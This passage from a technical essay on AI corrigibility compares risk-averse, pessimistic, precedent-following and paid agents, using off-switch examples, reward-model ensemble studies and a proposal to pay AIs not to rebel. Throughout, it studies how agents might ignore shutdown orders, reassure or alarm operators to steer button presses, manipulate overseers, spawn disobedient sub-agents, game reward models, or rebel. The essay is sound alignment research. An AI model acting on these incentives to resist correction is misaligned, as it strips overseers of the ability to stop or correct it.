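The agent prefers "red or yellow". Before it bets, someone who has seen the ball offers to tell the agent whether it is yellow. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, the agent has to choose between black and red. A bet on red is then worth 0 in the worst case, because every ball that isn't black could be yellow, which would mean that a ball that isn't yellow must be black. A bet on black is worth at least 3.33, because one ball in three is black even if none are yellow. So the agent would switch to black.

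An agent that accepts the offer ends up with the winnings of "black or yellow" whichever answer it gets. Beforehand, it values those winnings at 3.33, compared with 6.67 for declining the offer and betting on "red or yellow". It would therefore pay up to 3.33 to avoid hearing a true answer to a relevant question.

An agent that failed to foresee its own change of mind wouldn't be any better off. Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe one that pays a small fee to keep the option of betting on red, then bets on black, which it could have done without paying the fee. They think a rational agent should be embarrassed by either kind of behavior and should give up the rule that leads to it.

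Agents that know all the probabilities can also avoid information if they give extra weight to bad outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended such a rule, called risk-weighted expected utility. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) explains that the rule starts with the value of an option's worst outcome and adds each successive improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that improvement. The result is the ordinary expected value if r(p) = p, but a lower r(p), such as p², gives less weight to the possible improvements and more to the worst outcome. The tail average is an extreme version, in which r(p) stays at zero until p exceeds 1 − α.

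Buchak's explanation in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) is that evidence can mislead, and that the gains from good evidence don't always make up for this risk. As Campbell-Moore and Salow put it, evidence misleads in this sense if it justifies an action that turns out worse than what the agent would have done without it. The possible benefits always outweigh this risk for an expected-value agent, but they may not for an agent that prefers safe options.

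This also explains why caution pushes Rob and the greenhouse robot in opposite directions. Without an answer, a Rob with α at 15% would switch itself off, so the risk in asking is a mistaken "yes". For the greenhouse robot, which would keep heating, the risk is a mistaken "stop". Each robot gives extra weight to the answer that could wrongly move it away from the option it regards as safe. Whether it abstains or bypasses depends on which option that is.

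In the hotel example, suppose Alice errs 5% of the time and Rob keeps the final choice. After a "yes", the worst 15% of the remaining possibilities average about 6.1, so Rob would book, but it wouldn't after a "no". Before asking, however, Rob has to consider the results of both answers together. If it hears the answer and acts on it, the worst 15% of those results average −0.16, while switching off is worth 0. Rob therefore refuses to hear an answer that is right 95% of the time, even though asking carries no penalty, because it knows it would act on a "yes" that is occasionally mistaken.

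### Why this doesn't contradict the dominance argument

The dominance argument concerns answers that are always right and settle the choice. Schlee (1990), in *The Value of Information in Anticipated Utility Theory*, proved that perfect information never has negative value for agents with a closely related way of weighting outcomes, though imperfect information may. *The value of perfect information in nonlinear utility theory* (1991) extends the result for perfect information to any agent that satisfies a weak form of dominance, and Iskandar proves it for the worst-case rule over a set of probability distributions.

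An error-free "yes" or "no" is enough for Rob to choose the better of the two options without knowing exactly what the hotel is worth. In the urn example, by contrast, the answer is true but leaves open whether the ball is black or red. If the person who had seen the ball named a winning bet instead, the agent would have no reason to refuse the advice.

Neth adds that in the original off-switch game it makes no difference whether the human's decision takes effect automatically or the agent hears it and then chooses. The two setups differ only if signals can mislead or the agent is averse to information. An agent may refuse to defer to an automatic decision because the human could be wrong. An agent that keeps the final choice may refuse because it distrusts what it would do with the answer, or it may listen and then ignore the human. A cautious agent is therefore certain to value deferring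 only under assumptions that real people won't meet. Neth responds to the suggestion that designers should avoid such agents by arguing that many people are themselves sensitive to risk and may want AI systems that share their attitude.

Designers could instead change how the agent applies its rule over time. Rob's trouble at 5% is that it judges the same booking differently before and after Alice answers. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) identifies mishandled risk sensitivity as a lesser-known source of such inconsistency. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that an agent need not avoid evidence if it can stick to a plan made in advance, though they call this solution somewhat trivial. It is trivial for Rob, because the best plan by its original tail average is to listen to Alice and stay switched off whatever she answers.

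*Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) describes that version of the tail average and a "nested" one, which assesses the risk afresh at every stage and feeds each result into the assessment before it. For the nested version, a "yes" leads to a position worth 6.1 and a "no" to one worth 0. At an error rate of 5%, Alice says "no" 14% of the time, so the worst 15% of answers contain all of those and a further 1% of "yes" answers:

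(0.14 × 0 + 0.01 × 6.1) / 0.15 ≈ 0.41

This Rob asks Alice as long as her error rate is below 6.25%. At 6.25%, asking and switching off both score 0. This Rob has the same beliefs and α as the Rob that refused to listen.

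## Whether pessimism survives confidence and shared errors

So far, caution has affected Rob's choices because Rob gave some probability to Alice disliking the hotel. Suppose Rob becomes certain that booking is worth 40 to her. The average of its beliefs, the mean of the worst 15%, and the lowest value are then all 40. Hahami and colleagues' formula, which ranges from averaging to worst-case planning, gives −k log e<sup>−40/k</sup>, which is 40 for every k. Rob therefore books at any level of risk aversion, even if booking is really worth −50.

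Certainty can even give a cautious Rob a stronger reason not to ask than it gives an expected-value Rob. If Alice gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, she refuses one good booking in twenty, so asking lowers the expected value by 2. For a Rob that ranks options by their worst 15% of outcomes, those refusals make up a third of the outcomes that count. Asking then scores (0.05 × 0 + 0.10 × 40) / 0.15 ≈ 26.7, which is 13.3 less than the 40 for booking.

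### As confidence grows

Rob will rarely be completely certain. Suppose booking is worth either 40 or −50, and p is the probability that Rob gives to −50. This is how each rule values booking as p falls:

| p | Expected value | Tail average (worst 15%) | Worst case, β = 0.95 | Worst case over every possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31 | −20 | −50 | −50 |
| 4% | 36.4 | 16 | 40 | −50 |
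| 1% | 39.1 | 34 | 40 | −50 |
| 0.1% | 39.9 | 39.4 | 40 | −50 |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A small doubt changes the tail average much more than the plain average, but both approach 40. The worst case with β at 0.95 jumps to 40 as soon as p falls below 5%.

If Alice errs 5% of the time, Rob stops asking her when p falls below about 4%, whether it uses the expected value or the tail average. The tail average multiplies both the harm she would prevent and the good she would block by 1/0.15, so the balance between them doesn't change. In the earlier hotel example, caution kept Rob asking at higher error rates because many good bookings were worth more than the value at the edge of the tail, whereas here all the good bookings are worth the same.

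A pessimistic Rob with β at 0.95 never asks Alice. When p is 5% or more, asking has a worst case of −2.5, so Rob switches itself off. When p is below 5%, Rob books without asking, even between 4% and 5%, where an expected-value Rob would defer to her.

This resembles fully updated deference, because caution only makes an agent respond to the doubts it still has, and learning can remove those. Losing them is harmless if Rob's model of Alice is right, but if the model is wrong, Rob may misread her behavior as evidence for 40 when the truth is −50. Three observations that each seem nine times as likely under 40 as under −50 would lower p, the probability Rob gives to −50, from 50% to about 0.14%.

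Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent's probability of asking its mentor goes to 0. The proof relies on a lemma that, as evidence accumulates, each model in the agent's set either comes to match the true world in its predictions of what will happen next or loses all its probability. Eventually, even the least favorable model in the set gives nearly the right value for what the agent is doing. The agent asks only if a mentor seems likely to do better than this worst case, so it has less and less reason to ask.

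The lemma assumes that the agent's models include the true world, so the agent's growing confidence is justified. If the true world is missing, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent becomes confident in the right thing.

### Making Carey's faulty agent pessimistic

In Carey's example, a sign error makes the agent calculate the value of a risky action as 2 + 52θ instead of 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent therefore values the risky action at 28 on average and 2 in the worst case, while the safe action is worth 1. Pessimism reduces the risky action's apparent advantage from 27 to 1, but the agent still takes it. The agent also still ignores an order to stop, because stopping is worth only 0.

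Now suppose the designers include the correct formula among the hypotheses, and the agent gives it probability q. This adds a case, with probability q/2, in which the correct formula holds, θ is 1, and the risky action is worth −50. If the pessimist's set includes this case, the risky action's worst case is −50, so the agent takes the safe action.

An order to stop also becomes informative. Before, the agent could explain it only as a slip. If q is 1%, the harmful case starts with a probability of 0.5%. If the human gives the wrong order 0.5% of the time, her order to stop raises this to 50%, and even an expected-value agent stops. The table gives the smallest q that ensures each response:

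| Rule | To choose the safe action without an order | To obey an order to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 52% | 0.6% |
| Tail average (worst 15%) | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| Worst case, β = 0.95 | 10% | 0.05% |

Adding the right hypothesis is enough to make an expected-value agent obey, provided q is at least 0.6%. Caution helps most when nobody has given an order, perhaps because nobody has noticed the danger. But if q is 0, every rule fails both tests.

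Pessimism doesn't require the agent to consider the true reward function likely, or even to have it among its hypotheses. It needs at least one hypothesis under which the harmful action scores low, and that hypothesis must have enough probability for the agent to consider it. A crude hypothesis that disobeying an order is always disastrous could have made Carey's agent stop. The agent also needs an action that doesn't score badly under any of its hypotheses because, as Cohen notes in *Safety cases for Pessimism*, an agent can't act if its adversary can find a plausible way for every action to end badly.

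These requirements are weaker than requiring a correct posterior, which is an advantage of pessimism. But the designers still have to build a set of hypotheses broad enough to include one that reflects the harm. We can easily add the correct formula to Carey's example because we already know where the error is.

### Keeping a hypothesis alive

A designer could try to keep Rob cautious as it grows more confident by never removing hypotheses from its set. As the last column of the first table shows, booking then has a worst case of −50 as long as −50 remains possible, however small p becomes. But Rob also can't learn that booking is safe. Even if Alice accepted the same hotel a thousand times, Rob still wouldn't book it on its own.

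A less drastic method is to set a minimum probability for each hypothesis. If the hypothesis that booking is worth −50 always keeps a probability of at least 5%, Rob always has a reason to ask an Alice who errs 5% of the time. At that minimum, asking is worth 35.98 and booking 35.5 to an expected-value Rob, while by the tail average they are worth 13.2 and 10. The minimum therefore preserves deference even without risk aversion. But if booking is really worth 40, Alice's mistaken refusals lose her an average of 2 per booking for as long as Rob operates, because he can never become more than 95% sure that the booking is good.

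Floors also become impractical as the number of hypotheses grows. With three hypotheses and a floor of 5% on each, evidence can move 85% of the probability. With twenty, the floors use up all of it, so the agent can't learn anything. An agent with thousands of hypotheses would need very low floors, which would affect its decisions only where a hypothesis predicts an enormous loss.

A floor can also preserve a doubt that leads the robot to disobey. In the greenhouse example, the owner's order to stop heating lowered the probability that she treasured her plants from 10% to 2.7%, and an expected-value robot obeyed. If that probability cannot fall below 5%, the robot values heating at −4.25 and switching off at −5, so it keeps heating. The designer meant the floor to keep the robot open to correction, but it prevents the robot from learning enough from the owner's order to obey it.

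Cohen and Hutter's agent is more selective about which doubts it keeps. Ordinary experience doesn't make it dismiss the twin world, in which an unprecedented event leads to zero reward forever. But if the mentor sets a precedent by causing the event and the next reward is above zero, that reward immediately rules out the twin world.

Suppose nobody has ever disabled the agent's off switch. If disabling it is a simple enough event for the theorem to apply, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to do it. But if a mentor once disables the switch for maintenance and good rewards follow, the agent loses this reason to leave it alone. A narrower event, such as disabling the switch during an emergency, might still be unprecedented. So the agent can remain wary of new events long after it has almost stopped asking for help.

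### Caution in imitation learning

Researchers have tested cautious rules in systems that learn rewards from people, although mostly to improve performance. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) built an agent that maximizes a weighted mixture of its expected reward over possible reward functions and its average reward in the worst-case tail. A designer can choose any weighting, from only the expected reward to only the tail average.

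In one test, the agent managed a machine that aged through four stages, and at each stage it could replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing had a low average cost but a small chance of a very high one. The agent planned with 2,000 reward functions sampled from its beliefs and treated the worst 1% as the tail. An agent that only averaged over the reward functions never replaced anything, while a fully cautious one sometimes replaced parts in the two middle stages and always did so in the last. Intermediate levels of caution gave up a little expected reward for a large improvement in the worst outcomes.

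The other test used a small grid of white and red squares. The agent had to infer the penalty for each color from a single demonstration, which reached an exit using only white squares. The demonstration did not cover one corner, where the shortest route crossed red. An agent that planned for the average reward took that shortcut. A fully cautious agent also cut through red, because some plausible reward functions penalized white squares nearly as much as red ones, and a longer route would cross more white squares. When Brown and colleagues instead had the agent measure its performance relative to the demonstrator's, the fully cautious version avoided red altogether. As with the robot in Lavaland, the choice of reference point mattered as much as being cautious.

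Both tests are good evidence that caution changes behavior when demonstrations leave the reward unclear. But in the grid test, Brown and colleagues judged each policy on the same sampled reward functions that their agent used for planning, so the test can't show what happens if those samples don't include the true reward function. They state that the method does not guarantee safety. A person also could not stop the agent in either test, so neither measured deference.

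*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method with a different training algorithm. It reports significant improvements over other methods when limited demonstrations leave the reward highly ambiguous. Caution should help most in such cases, since the rules give increasingly similar results as the posterior narrows.

### Ensembles of reward models

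For language models, researchers have often approximated a set of hypotheses by training several reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five on the same data with different random seeds. They used a larger reward model in place of human judgment, first to label the preference data and later to score the results. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

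The experiment compared three ways of combining the five scores: taking the mean, taking the minimum, and subtracting a penalty from the mean when the models disagreed. Overoptimization begins when a higher score starts to mean a worse answer. When a system chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, the minimum and the penalized mean showed no overoptimization, but the plain mean did with the flipped labels. All three rules improved final performance over a single reward model, by up to about 75% with flipped labels.

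In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the original language model eliminated the rest. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, which substantially reduced performance. This is strong evidence for caution in that setting, but Coste and colleagues note that the minimum rule depends on at least one ensemble member not overestimating the reward, a condition that Carey's agent did not meet.

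Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles on harder data, including human preferences. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five separately pretrained language models. All 25 had similar accuracy on data like their training data, but on two of the tasks, those with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

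Ensembles helped, especially diverse ones. On a summarization task with the largest reward models, choosing answers by the mean score of five separately pretrained models beat the original system 90% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% for five models that shared their pretraining and averaged 85.3% for single models. The minimum rule generally did worse than the alternatives, though it did slightly better than the mean with smaller models on the summarization task.

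But ensembles didn't prevent errors that all the members shared. An assistant trained to be helpful began to format about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward models had learned from people's preferences between summaries. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training can move a language model's outputs far from the examples the reward models learned from, where all the reward models make the same mistake.

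No cautious rule can correct such a mistake from the scores alone. Suppose five reward models overrate an answer by the same amount c. The mean, the minimum and the tail average all rise by c, and the penalty for disagreement doesn't change, so a rule that uses any of them also overrates the answer by c. Rob's certainty about the hotel is the extreme case, in which every hypothesis gives the same wrong value.

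Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that any set of scores from a group of judges fits both a good answer that they rate correctly and a worse answer that they all overrate. Only evidence from outside the group can distinguish the two. A human's order to stop could be such evidence, but a confident agent may no longer ask for it.

Adding more judges helps only as far as their errors differ. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, the mean score is as accurate as that of this many independent judges:

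J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ between judges' errors is 0.5, five judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under 2. Afrin and Shihab found, in one of their tests on real reward models, that a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges.

They also compared ways of combining five judges on 120 school maths problems, with 32 candidate answers for each. The minimum rule selected a correct answer for 13 problems and the plain mean for 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the other rules clearly beat the mean either. Using all five judges was somewhat better than using one, and the scores overstated quality much less. The small language model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, so a larger test might reveal differences that this one missed.

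### Recent pessimistic methods

More recent work has stronger mathematics but often depends on similar assumptions. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) describes a system that ranks answers by a lower confidence bound, which is the estimated reward minus an allowance for uncertainty. The gap between its choice and the best available answer shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of feedback.

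The allowance for uncertainty shrinks as ratings accumulate, which is desirable if the feedback is sound. But suppose all the raters share a bias that makes an answer look 1 point better than it is, and the allowance is 20/√n for n ratings. With 100 ratings, the allowance is 2, so the lower bound is 1 point below the true value. With 10,000 ratings, the bias remains but the allowance falls to 0.2, so the lower bound is 0.8 points above the true value.

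*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the minimum rule to an ensemble of language models trained directly on preferences. The method derives a reward estimate from each model, treats the estimates as independent, and uses the lowest. But Afrin and Shihab's result implies that comparing the estimates with each other cannot verify that they are independent.

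*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* takes the worst case over a region of plausible reward functions. Eisenstein and colleagues had already objected to earlier methods that do this, because such regions account for having too few preference comparisons but not for the possibility that pretraining left the network with the wrong features.

Choosing among more candidate answers doesn't necessarily help. In a simplified model, *From Curiosity to Caution* proves that the most any system can gain by choosing among N random answers grows roughly as √(2 log N). Afrin and Shihab's bound on how far the chosen answer's score can overstate its quality grows at the same rate. Going from 2 candidates to 32 therefore raises that bound by a factor of about 2.2, and a shared error can cancel much of what the extra candidates might have gained.

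These experiments measured output quality, and none included an off switch. The shutdown tests described earlier varied how clearly people told a language model to comply, not how unsure the model was that its task was worthwhile. A direct test would train two copies of a language model on the same task, one with a single reward model and one with a cautious rule for combining several. It would then give both copies a chance to disable a shutdown script, including in cases where all the reward models wrongly score continuing above shutting down.

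## Whether caution amounts to accepting correction

A cautious agent has a reason to obey an order to stop only if disobeying would turn out badly under at least one of its hypotheses. Designers can't think of every such hypothesis, but Cohen and Hutter's agent has one for every simple event that has never happened. Ignoring a shutdown order can be such an event, and then the agent might meet some of Soares and colleagues' criteria for corrigibility even though nobody designed it to.

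### Disobedience as an unprecedented event

Suppose operators order a shutdown by sending a fixed signal, and the agent can either shut itself down or do something else. Doing something else after the signal arrives is then an event. If that event has never happened, the theorem about precedent implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The same applies to disabling the shutdown button.

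The first of these is very easy to detect. A program only has to compare the latest observation with the latest action, which takes the same amount of time at every step. Even the narrowest set of world-models that Cohen and Hutter allow should permit enough computation time for this check. Simple events also require a lower pessimism level β than complicated ones.

This does not depend on the agent's opinion of the order. An off-switch robot overrides the human once it is confident enough that she is wrong. A pessimistic agent may be just as confident, but its hypotheses also include the twin world, in which disobedience leads to a reward of zero forever. Every model in the agent's full set has such a twin, so an agent with false beliefs about the world can still have a reason to obey. A crude hypothesis of this sort could have stopped Carey's faulty agent.

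Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with the same probability as in the main theorem, an unprecedented event within the complexity limits is useless to the agent as a means to reward. If the agent's next action would disable the button for the first time, any plan containing that action has a worst-case value of 0, whatever the agent could do afterwards. A small saving therefore makes no difference to this agent, although it could lead an agent under utility indifference to avoid its button.

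These guarantees still depend on a high enough β and on the true world being among the agent's models. If the true world is missing, each model the agent comes to favor may lose its probability in turn, and its twin loses probability with it.

### The first order

Obeying a shutdown order for the first time is also unprecedented, so it too has a twin world, in which shutting down leads to zero reward forever. If β is high enough to include both twins in the set, obeying and disobeying both have a worst-case value of 0, so the agent asks its mentor.

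The mentor's choice then shapes what the agent does later. Suppose the operators restart the agent after any shutdown and give it a positive reward, which rules out the twin world for whatever the mentor did:

| What the mentor has done after an order | Worst case of shutting down | Worst case of carrying on | What the agent does at the next order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because there has been no order | 0 | 0 | Asks the mentor |
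| Shut down | Above 0 | 0 | Shuts down |
| Carried on | 0 | Above 0 | Carries on |
| Each at least once | Above 0 | Above 0 | Whichever scores higher |

If the mentor gave the shutdown order, she will presumably confirm it, and the agent will obey from then on. But suppose the first order is a false alarm and the mentor sensibly ignores it. The agent then has a precedent for carrying on and none for shutting down, so its caution favors ignoring the next order, which may be genuine.

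A permanent shutdown is different because the operators can't reward the agent afterwards. If the agent expects no reward once it is off, obeying always scores 0. As long as nobody has disobeyed, the agent asks its mentor every time. Breaking Cohen and Hutter's rule that real rewards stay above zero would affect only the performance guarantees, not the safety guarantees.

Designers could prevent bad precedents by choosing a mentor that always obeys. Cohen and Hutter prove that as β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever does something its mentor would never do goes to 0, provided that a program within the complexity limits can check whether the mentor would ever take a given action. The check is easy if the mentor is a program that shuts down at every signal. It is much harder if the mentor is a person, because it requires an accurate model of that person, and there may be few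 actions that a person has exactly zero chance of taking. So a pessimistic agent can inherit obedience from its mentor, but only if the mentor is already obedient.

### Reasons to influence the button

Soares and colleagues' first criterion is that the agent should shut down when someone presses the button. This agent probably meets it, given the right precedent and a high enough β. Their second criterion, that the agent should have no reason to prevent the press, is harder to meet. The agent avoids disabling the button, but it may have gentler ways of preventing a press.

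Before anyone has given an order, the agent scores its plans as though it will carry them out without the mentor, and both obeying and disobeying an order have a worst-case value of 0. Suppose ordinary work earns 0.8 and there is a 20% chance of an order at the outset. Working normally then has a worst-case value of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the agent spends some effort reassuring the operators, its work earns only 0.75 but the chance of an order drops to 5%, so the worst-case value is 0.95 × 0.75 ≈ 0.71. The agent therefore reassures them. The theorem about precedent doesn't prevent this, since the agent and its mentor have probably reassured operators many times before.

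Demonstrating a shutdown helps because the agent then expects some reward r after obeying. Working normally is then worth 0.64 + 0.2r, and reassuring the operators is worth about 0.71 + 0.05r. The agent stops trying to prevent shutdown orders once r exceeds about 0.48.

If r is too high, however, the agent may violate the third criterion, which forbids it from causing the press. Suppose the agent could alarm the operators by working badly, which would lower its earnings to 0.75 and raise the chance of an order to 90%. Doing so becomes its best plan once r exceeds about 0.81. The designers must therefore keep the reward after a shutdown between 0.48 and 0.81, which is the same compensation problem that utility indifference had.

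Precedent does give some protection against the most direct violation. In a comment on Cohen and Hutter's proposal, Rohin Shah gave the example of a big red button, which the agent will probably never push unless it has seen the mentor push it. If the button is the agent's own off switch, the agent probably won't be the first to push it. But it could still get the operators to push it by working badly, if bad work has alarmed them before.

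### Manipulation and sub-agents

Soares and colleagues also want an agent that doesn't manipulate its programmers. One could describe manipulation as an event, such as "the agent sent a message that changed the operator's mind by deceiving her". A program that detects this event would need a model of what she believed and why she changed her mind, so it would be far more complicated than one that checks whether the agent ignored a signal.

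The pessimism that the theorem requires rises quickly with the complexity of detecting the event. Suppose the agent's prior halves a twin's probability for every extra bit in the program that detects the event, and the twin for ignoring an order starts at one in a million. If the program for detecting manipulation is 30 bits longer, its twin starts at about one in 10<sup>15</sup>. To keep the chance of a first violation below 1%, 1 − β must then be below about 10<sup>−17</sup>. The 30-bit figure is probably a large underestimate, since 30 bits is less than four characters of text.

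Because designers can't raise β for manipulation alone, a β this high also brings in twins for a vast number of harmless events that are equally simple to describe. The agent would then treat many useful new actions as potentially disastrous.

The criterion about sub-agents causes a similar difficulty. "The agent started a program on another computer" is a simple event, and avoiding it would prevent the agent from creating disobedient sub-agents in this way. It would also prevent useful ones, and the protection would disappear the first time the mentor started a harmless program. The designers want the agent to avoid starting a program that will someday ignore an order, but no algorithm can determine this for every program. They could use a limited check, such as simulating the program's first million steps to see whether it ignores an order, but it might start disobeying later.

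The last criterion is that the agent should otherwise maximize its normal utility function. This agent doesn't, because it applies the worst-case rule to everything it does. It eventually matches its mentor, but it may give up large expected gains on tasks unrelated to the button.

### Paying an agent not to rebel

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, proposes a different kind of caution, in which agents are trained to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. Companies would still try to give the agents good goals. If an agent ended up with a bad goal anyway, such as making paperclips, it might accept a small, reliable wage to spend on paperclips instead of gambling on a rebellion.

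Forethought recommends the utility function 1 − e<sup>−αw</sup>, where w is the agent's wealth and α sets its risk aversion. With w in dollars and α at 0.01, the first $100 raises utility from 0 to 0.63 and the second $100 raises it to 0.86, but no amount of wealth can raise it above 1.

Suppose an agent thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it vast resources and will otherwise leave it with nothing. Rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5. People offer it x dollars to cooperate, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will pay. Cooperating is better if

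0.51 × (1 − e<sup>−0.01x</sup>) > 0.5

which requires x to be above 100 × ln 51, or about 393.18. An offer of $394 gives an expected utility of 0.50008, so the agent cooperates. Forethought calculates that this is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day if the agent discounts future payments at 10% a year. An agent with no risk aversion would demand 98% of everything it could win by rebelling.

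In general, the payment must exceed

(1/α) × ln( P(paid) / (P(paid) − P(success)) )

where P(paid) is the chance that people keep their promise and P(success) is the chance that the rebellion succeeds. With α at 0.01, this gives:

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance of being paid | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | $81 |
| 50% | 51% | $393 |
| 50% | 50% | No amount is enough |
| 99% | 99.9% | $471 |
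| 99% | 98% | No amount is enough |

The proposal fails if the agent is nearly certain to succeed or doesn't trust the offer. Forethought replies that less powerful agents will come first, and that developers could pay them to reveal their real goals and help with safety research. Developers can make their offers credible by paying what they promise and setting up legally binding trusts. But they control almost everything an agent sees, and fake offers from developers or users could make it doubt the real ones.

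The level of risk aversion matters less than one might expect. With α at 0.000001, the payment in the main example rises to $3.94 million, which might still be worth paying for very capable work. Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because with α at 0.1, an agent would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $394.

### Whether the preference would last

Forethought argues that a sophisticated agent would face no pressure to reason its way out of preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe, even though that preference looks foolish. Because the agent maximizes expected utility, nobody can exploit it through a series of trades that guarantees it a loss. It also has no reason to avoid free information, unlike the cautious Rob that refused to hear Alice's answer.

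The agent also turns down a series of independent gambles if it would turn down each one individually. It turns down a gamble with uncertain winnings X if the average of e<sup>−αX</sup> is above 1. For a series of independent gambles, these averages multiply, so the product is also above 1. Many other risk-averse agents would accept a long enough series, which might lead them to start accepting the individual gambles.

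This is a strong argument that the preference is consistent, but training still has to produce it. Forethought cites experiments by Kristina Zhang and colleagues in which language models learned risk aversion from small gambles and carried it over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically large ones. That is encouraging, but the large stakes were necessarily hypothetical, and nobody can safely test a model by giving it a real chance to take over the world. Forethought accepts that a model with ambitious goals might make cautious choices during training only to avoid having them changed.

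### Objections to paid cooperation

Critics argue that payment may only delay a rebellion until the agent is likely to win. An agent without risk aversion might rebel early and fail, giving people much clearer evidence of the danger than a negotiated confession would. Supporters reply that there is a real risk the early rebellion would succeed. A cautious agent seems safer, but only if people use the extra time to solve the underlying problem.

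Outsiders could also pay the agent, and its low price makes it easy to hire for anyone it trusts. Forethought expects agents to trust their developers more than strangers, who might be testing them or might not pay. If the agent in the main example thought an outsider had a 50% chance of paying, it would choose the developers' $394 over even an offer of the whole universe. But if it thought the chance was 60%, the outsider could win it over for $180.

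Payment works less well for tasks that people can't check. An agent paid only when people like its safety plan has a reason to tell them what they want to hear. Forethought suggests paying a bonus later, once people can judge the work. But the agent's wage leaves it little reason to want a bonus. Suppose it earns $500 regardless, and honest work also has a 40% chance of earning a later bonus of $500. To this agent, that chance is worth only about as much as a guaranteed $51. If an unwelcome conclusion raised the chance of losing both payments by 0.3%, the agent would do better to avoid it. A smaller wage would make the bonus more attractive but would give less protection against rebellion.

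An agent that cares about outcomes in the wider world may also refuse orders it considers dangerous. Forethought calculates how much extra risk such an agent would accept in return for payment. If the agent has a 90% chance of being paid even in a catastrophe, and can use the money to soften the catastrophe by its own standards, it will follow an order that makes a catastrophe up to about ten times as likely. If it thinks shutting down would make a catastrophe 1,000 times as likely, it will shut down only with at least a 99.9% chance of being paid.

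A wage gives an agent no reason to accept being switched off permanently, because the wage then ends. The developers would have to promise a lump sum and spend it on the agent's goals after the shutdown. Setting that sum raises the compensation problem again. If it is too small, the agent may resist, and if it is worth more than the remaining wages, the agent has a reason to get itself shut down.

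### Four responses to the same order

Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that the job it is doing is worth +1 to people, and gives a 0.1% chance to the job being worth −5. Stopping is worth 0. Someone orders the agent to shut down, and people give the wrong order 1% of the time.

A corrigible agent stops when ordered to. An expected-value agent that defers in order to learn treats the order as evidence. If the order raises the probability that the job is harmful from 0.1% to 9%, continuing is worth 0.91 × 1 − 0.09 × 5 = 0.46, so the agent continues. An agent that respects precedent stops if its mentor has always obeyed such orders, even if it has the same beliefs about the job. A paid agent compares its chance of being paid for stopping with its chance of successfully resisting.

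| Agent | When it is confident | When the human errs | When the order is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defers to learn | Acts without asking and may override an order | Ignores her if she errs too often | Relies on its model of her |
| Respects precedent | Won't be the first to disobey, but asks less and less | Obeys mistaken orders, and may copy a mentor who wrongly ignored one | Asks the mentor if both responses are unprecedented |
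| Is paid | Resists if it is surer of success than of payment | Obeys mistaken orders for pay, but may resist if she has broken promises | Obeys if it trusts that she will pay |
| Is corrigible | Obeys | Obeys, even if the order is mistaken | Obeys |

An agent rewarded for obeying can be completely certain of what people want and still obey, but it becomes harder to stop as it grows more powerful. An agent that respects precedent responds to correction the same way however certain or powerful it is, as long as the precedent is intact.

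The agents also respond differently to a new kind of order. Suppose the first order had been to accept retraining rather than to shut down. The paid agent would want to spend its money first, because retraining might stop it from caring about paperclips. The agent that respects precedent would ask its mentor to decide, but retraining might remove the pessimism that made it ask. A corrigible agent would accept the retraining and try to preserve the operators' ability to correct whatever replaced it.
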